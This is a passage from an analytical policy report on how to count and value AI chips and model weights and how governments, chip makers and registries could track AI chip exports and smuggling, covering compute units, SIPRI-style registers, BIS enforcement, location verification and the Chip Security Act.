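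The computing power that a dollar buys also changes. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, it rose by a factor of about two and a half between early 2023 and the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. A billion dollars would have bought about 35,000 H100e at the start of that period and 88,000 at the end.

### What peak operations leave out

Memory is the most important omission. To write text for a single user, a chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory for each new word or part of a word. An H100 can read 70 billion one-byte weights about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 would write faster despite having 15% of the H100's computing speed. With many users at once, each reading of the weights serves all of them, so computing speed matters more.

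ChinaTalk therefore considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. It estimates that Chinese customers lawfully bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. If each H20 counted as one H100 for running models, the total would be more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. So the choice of unit can matter more than the entire dispute about how many chips were smuggled.

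Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new measure from November 2026, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI used it to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, grew 4.6 times in a year. Over the same period, 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Such an index is better for estimating how much a country can use AI, but H100e is still a reasonable guide to training capacity.

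Even for training, H100e doesn't account for networking between chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A hundred smuggled servers in a hundred buildings contain as many H100e as a hundred in one hall, but they are far less useful for training one large model.

Adding connection speed to a unit makes it more complete, but also gives manufacturers another number to adjust. The October 2022 export controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and connection speed, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the A800 and H800 to China. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with a simpler one that ignored connection speed.

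Software matters as well, because a chip reaches its rated speed only if programs can use it fully. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing speed at a third of its price, so on paper the two offered the same computing speed per dollar. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice.

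Finally, chips wear out, but Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired chips from its totals, and ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out ones. SIPRI avoids this problem because it counts what countries receive each year, not what their armed forces still have. Chip trackers add up several years of deliveries to estimate what a country has now, so the omission matters more as the chips age. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. Smuggled chips may fail sooner, since Nvidia does not service them.

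SIPRI's 40% rule wouldn't solve this. A second-hand H100 is as fast as a new one until it breaks, so a discount would have to reflect how much longer the chip is likely to last.

### Can anyone put a value on model weights?

Weights are much harder to value than chips because a copy costs almost nothing to make and the sender keeps the original. A developer that sends a model to six countries loses only exclusivity, whereas if France delivers six Rafales to Qatar, it has six fewer aircraft.

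A copy's usefulness also depends on the receiver's chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the receiver needs at least 13 of them to run a one-terabyte model, or in practice two servers with eight each. With the same file, a group with 16 H100s could run one copy of the model, while a company with 16,000 could run about 1,000.

How much of a given ability a chip can support also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the group obtained a newer model, the same 16 chips could therefore support far more of a given ability a year later.

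Researchers could consider at least four units for the model itself.

Training compute is already a weak guide to the abilities of distilled models, and what a given amount indicates also changes over time. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an amount that matches the leading models today would be 4% of what they use in two years.

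**Training cost** is closest to SIPRI's method, which starts from production costs. It is hard to decide which costs to include. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Training cost also measures what the developer spent, even though the receiver may have been able to build something similar for much less by the time the weights arrived.

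**A benchmark index** measures ability more directly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a scale that combines nearly 40 tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as SIPRI values other weapons by reference to its core set. Unlike TIVs, these scores can't be added up, so two models that score 130 are not equivalent to one that scores 260. The scores also don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Epoch AI could just as well have chosen 30 and 50. A general index can also hide an unusual strength in hacking or biology.

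**Months behind the frontier** is the easiest unit to understand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at four months for open-weight models. But this unit makes a transfer look smaller as time passes. A model file on a criminal's hard drive falls further behind as the frontier advances, yet it can do as much harm to an unprotected hospital as before.

None of these would work as a TIV for weights. It is better to record which model someone received and when, and, separately, how many chips the receiver can use. Researchers can then test the model for whichever ability worries them.

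### How SIPRI counts weapons made under licence

Licensed production is the closest thing in the arms trade to a transfer of model weights. The supplier gives the buyer a design and permission to build from it, and still has the design afterwards. SIPRI counts the finished weapons when the buyer's armed forces receive them, and puts no value on the design itself. In 2011, for example, SIPRI credited Germany with 55 helicopters that a factory in the United States had built under a German licence, valued at 2.2 million TIV each, or 121 million in total.

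For AI, the equivalent would be to count running copies of a model instead of files. The idea is sound, since harm comes from using a model and not from storing it. But outsiders can't see how many copies are running on a private server the way they can see new helicopters at an air base.

SIPRI's rule on permission is an even bigger obstacle. According to *Monitoring international arms transfers*, SIPRI leaves out weapons if it is confident that the manufacturer built them without a valid licence or in breach of one. Applied to AI, this rule would exclude stolen weights. It would probably also exclude ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool based on Llama, because Meta's licence prohibited military use. These are among the cases that a monitor of dangerous capabilities would most want to include.

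Permission can also be hard to establish. Russia's armed forces received 15 An-148 transport aircraft that a Russian factory had built under a Ukrainian licence from 2005. Ukraine had banned military exports to Russia in 2014, and SIPRI could not tell whether the licence was still valid. It kept the aircraft in the database with a note about the doubt, so Russia appeared as the second-largest recipient of Ukrainian arms in 2016–20.

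### A sample register entry

SIPRI's register of individual deals is a better model for AI chips than its TIV totals, because anyone can recalculate totals from it if a better unit is found. The entry below applies SIPRI's conventions, including its brackets around uncertain figures, to the Super Micro case and adds fields for intermediary, end user and H100e.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier | United States |
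| Intermediary | "Company-1", South-East Asia |
| Recipient | China |
| End user | Unknown |
| Number ordered | (80,000) |
| Designation | (B200, about half; H100 or H200, the rest) |
| Description | AI chips, in servers |
| Year of order | (2023) |
| Years of delivery | (2024–2025) |
| Number delivered | (60,000) |
| H100e delivered | (106,000) |
| Comments | Alleged in a US indictment unsealed in March 2026. One defendant has pleaded guilty; another has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. Company-1 bought servers worth about $2.5 billion; prosecutors expressly say that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Number of chips estimated from value. Number delivered is the midpoint of 40,000 and 80,000. |

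Almost every figure is in brackets. SIPRI's convention is weak for this purpose because brackets mark a number as uncertain without showing how uncertain it is. A range of 40,000 to 80,000 would be more informative than (60,000), and a chip register should give ranges where possible.

SIPRI excludes illegal deliveries, so its database would omit this entry even if the servers were weapons. That exclusion is fairly recent. An earlier version of SIPRI's rules, which contains examples from 2021, included illegal deliveries if the supplier had made them voluntarily. A register of smuggled chips would have to follow the older rule.

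The entry would probably need correcting later. If the trial in March 2027 produces invoices that list the chip models, researchers could replace the estimated number ordered with an exact one. The number delivered would stay in brackets until someone established how many of the servers reached China.

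## What can governments and chip makers see that outsiders cannot?

Much of the information missing from that sample entry already exists in non-public records. Super Micro knows which chips were in the servers it sold to Company-1, and Company-1's bank knows who sent it money. The table lists the main closed sources on AI chips.

| Closed source | Who holds it | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
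| Licence applications | BIS | Buyer, end user, chip model and quantity, before the sale | Sales that need no licence; smugglers who don't apply |
| Export declarations | US customs and the Census Bureau | Exporter, consignee and value of each shipment | Goods that never pass through the United States |
| End-use inspections | BIS | Whether the chips are where the buyer promised | Few visits, each lasting a day or so |
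| Subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents) | Prosecutors | Contracts, invoices and private messages | Little force abroad; investigators need a suspect first |
| Bank reports | US Treasury | Who paid whom | Banks often don't know what the money bought |
| Intelligence | Spy agencies | Intercepted messages and informers | Agencies may not share it |
| Sales records | Chip and server makers | Serial numbers and first buyers | Later resales |
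| Warranty records | Chip and server makers | Where a chip is when it breaks | Owners of smuggled chips avoid the maker |
| Reporting software | Nvidia | Rough location and condition of running chips | Chips whose owners don't run it |

American export declarations miss many AI servers, because exporters file them when goods leave the United States and many servers go directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia. Until November 2026, such a sale to a Malaysian-owned company usually needed no US licence, so the US government might have had no document about it and had to ask Nvidia. Nvidia's answers can be wrong, as its count of Megaspeed's purchases apparently was.

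Warranty records have a similar weakness. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China that repaired banned Nvidia chips, so the chips' owners didn't have to contact Nvidia.

Officials can also create evidence that would not otherwise exist. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert.

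### Inspections and the people who do them

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an officer checks before the sale whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits afterwards to see whether the goods are there and the buyer is using them as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) explains that BIS specialists first search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. After the visit they rate the result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A result can be unverified simply because the officer couldn't get in.

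The *Annual Report to Congress* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year to September 2025, an average of about 25 per country. Only 54 took place before the sale, although BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025. The checks cover everything under BIS's export controls, and the report gives no separate figure for AI chips.

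In fiscal 2024 BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification, or roughly one in 10,000. That ratio makes BIS look worse than it is, because the 1.8 million seem to include ordinary goods not worth inspecting. The auditors' other findings are more damaging. Of the 642 verifications that BIS selected for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020–24, 99 were still open months or years later. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, and its managers learned this only from the auditors. In 13 other cases, staff had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list, so BIS was not using what it knew about these buyers to screen later exports.

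In a May 2026 audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also found weaknesses in how BIS picks risky shipments. Even if BIS picked them perfectly, its results would be a poor basis for estimating total smuggling, because inspectors go where they expect trouble and the failure rate at those sites doesn't represent all exports.

| BIS resources | Amount | Fiscal year |
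|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $191 million | 2025 |
| Total budget | $235 million | 2026 |
| Total budget, requested | $450 million | 2027 |
| Enforcement arm | $87 million | 2025 |
| Funded positions | 585 | 2024 |

The 2026 and 2027 figures come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, and the enforcement figure comes from Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Company-1 alone allegedly bought servers worth almost 30 times the enforcement arm's annual funding.

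BIS may not get all the money it wants. For 2026 the White House requested $313 million, according to Grunewald and Fist, and BIS received $235 million.

Published accounts disagree about how many positions the 2027 request would fund. Mondaq's article describes 1,077 additional positions, while Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* seems to treat 1,077 as the total. A total is more plausible, because GAO counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024 and the additions that law firms list come to 465, which together make 1,050, close to 1,077. The additions include 290 enforcement agents and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, 40 more export control officers abroad. Those 40 may matter most for chips, because BIS has had few such officers in Asia.

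BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which the agency presents as proof of tougher enforcement. But one settlement, with the design software company Cadence, supplied $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. A total that depends so heavily on one case is weak evidence of how much smuggling BIS detects. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also describes significant staff turnover and slower licensing, though by BIS's own figures the slowdown in 2025 was small, from an average of 60 days per application to 62.

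### What an H200 exporter has to disclose

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales makes the exporter collect information that BIS would otherwise have to find for itself. To qualify for case-by-case review, the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an exporter to provide:

- the number of chips of that model it has shipped to customers in the United States, with evidence that exports to China and Macau stay within the 50% cap
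- the chip's computing speed, memory speed and capacity, connection speed and peak power use, with an explanation of any changes since launch
- confirmation from an independent American laboratory that the chips match this description
- a description of how the buyer screens its own customers and protects the site
- a list of intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent company is.

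The rule's introduction states the cap in shipments, while its legal text states it in total processing performance. The two measures are equivalent for a single chip model.

The laboratory must test chips in the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the country on its way to China. American officials therefore get an export declaration for it, which they wouldn't get for a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. The tests show what the chip is but not who will use it, so BIS relies on the exporter to get that information from the Chinese buyer. BIS says it will routinely check the exporter's statements, but it has little freedom to investigate inside China.

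Under one licence condition, if the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence doesn't cover, unless BIS agrees. BIS would have trouble noticing a breach because weights are easy to copy.

### How to check a chip's location from a distance

Location verification could replace some visits. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message quickly enough, it must be nearby. The check has five steps:

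1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from that particular chip and that nobody prepared it in advance.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
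5. Other servers repeat the test. The chip must be somewhere inside all the circles.

The calculation in step 4 is:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore tests a chip that should be in Johor, just across the strait, and gets an answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. A smuggler could try to save time with a radio link, since radio waves travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, but that would only raise the limit to 300 kilometres.

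A slow answer is much less informative. An answer after 25 milliseconds puts the chip within 2,500 kilometres of the server, a circle that includes Hainan and part of the Chinese mainland. But the chip could also be in Johor on a congested network. The test can prove that a chip is close to a server, but not that it is far away. The trusted servers also have to be near the data centres. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so even a 2-millisecond answer to a server there would not rule out China.

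A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could leave a small computer in Johor to respond in place of the chip, which is in Shenzhen. A chip that never responds may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. A chip that stays in Johor will pass the location test every time, even if a Chinese company is renting it.

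### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system combines these data with communication delays and other measurements to estimate the chips' locations.

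Nvidia made the tool compulsory in stages. In early November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with the tool to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 data centre chips and that Nvidia would continue its own site visits.

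Even if all 100,000 chips were Blackwells, they would amount to about 250,000 H100e, or only roughly 1% of the world total implied by Epoch AI's smuggling study. The new requirement will raise that share, but it doesn't cover a manufacturer or university that buys its own servers, or a trader who never installs them. It would be most useful against a company like Megaspeed, because Nvidia could compare the number of chips the company bought with the number reporting from its sites.

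Customers may accept the software if it helps them buy chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to install it if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

China has objected to tracking on security grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, and cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or a remote off switch. A timing test needs neither, but a data centre owner has to trust that the program running it does nothing else. Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence open source, which lets customers inspect the code. That may reassure some companies, but it is unlikely to satisfy a government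 that regards any report to an American company as a risk.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks by law, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies send to a foreign country or transfer within one. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

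The department could choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, lists inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chip. Monitoring would gain far more from a signed answer from every chip than from an annual letter from every owner, which would add little. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, which gives owners time to prepare. This criticism is fair, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

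In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him otherwise. He says they never put anything in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm this.

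Foster has an interest in the bill, and nobody else has publicly confirmed the conversation. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November is better evidence, because the company is very unlikely to have required software that couldn't estimate a chip's location at all. The industry's objection is stronger if it means that nobody has tested such a system against smugglers who are trying to defeat it. Foster wants to go further in the new year, with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and would have that licence checked before the chip could connect.

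By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, and Faisal reports that Tim Scott's approval was the last needed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill before the president could sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures will probably become law if they stay in the bill. If the one-year deadline also stays in, the tracking requirement might not start until the end of 2027.

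The AI Overwatch Act, which contains the proposed ban on Blackwell sales, would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Lawmakers would therefore have to see some licensing data before a sale happened.

### How much of this reaches the public?

US law normally keeps licence applications confidential. A 2025 law requires BIS to report every year on end-use checks and on licences involving listed companies, but Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains that the reports go to congressional committees.

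On 19 November 2026 the chairman of one of those committees, Brian Mast, published licensing data himself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names these buyers, with subsidiaries counted under their parent companies here:

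| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |

These companies account for 572,000 of the approved chips. Outsiders could hardly have learned these numbers from tenders, which private companies rarely publish.

The tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped sending H200s to China. The figures are therefore a ceiling on what companies could lawfully have sent under these licences, and researchers shouldn't add them to China's total. If all 879,000 chips were H200s and reached China, they would add more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The names in the tables are still useful, because an investigator who finds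 H200s at Alibaba now knows that they may be legal.

The committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. This is an allegation about the intermediaries, and the committee's chairman chose what to publish.

A single release by one politician is not a dependable source, so some researchers have proposed permanent records. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report large transfers, a duty they think BIS could introduce under its existing powers. They also suggest that BIS could make regular proof of location a condition of importing chips. In 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed an international registry to which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report transfers of AI chips.

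Neither kind of record would automatically be public, and companies would resist publishing their customers' names. A registry could still help outsiders without naming anyone. It could publish quarterly totals for each country, much as the UN Register publishes annual totals for tanks. Or it could let an investigator submit the serial number of a server in Shanghai and learn which country it was supposed to be in. Gigabyte has shown that a manufacturer can answer this kind of question from its own files.

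### What governments still can't see

Governments often see only their own part of a case. Malaysia, for example, had to ask the United States who its own chip importers were. A shared registry might fix that, but only among countries that joined it.

Even a complete register of exported chips would leave out those Huawei makes and installs in China. It would also show little about how the exported chips are used. The November 2026 rule makes companies check who will rent large amounts of computing power, but a customer can lie about who owns it or what it is training.

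Once a model's weights are published, even the developer doesn't know who has copies, so there may be no confidential record to obtain. Intelligence agencies could discover that a particular group runs GLM-5.3 on its own server, but probably only if they were already watching the group.
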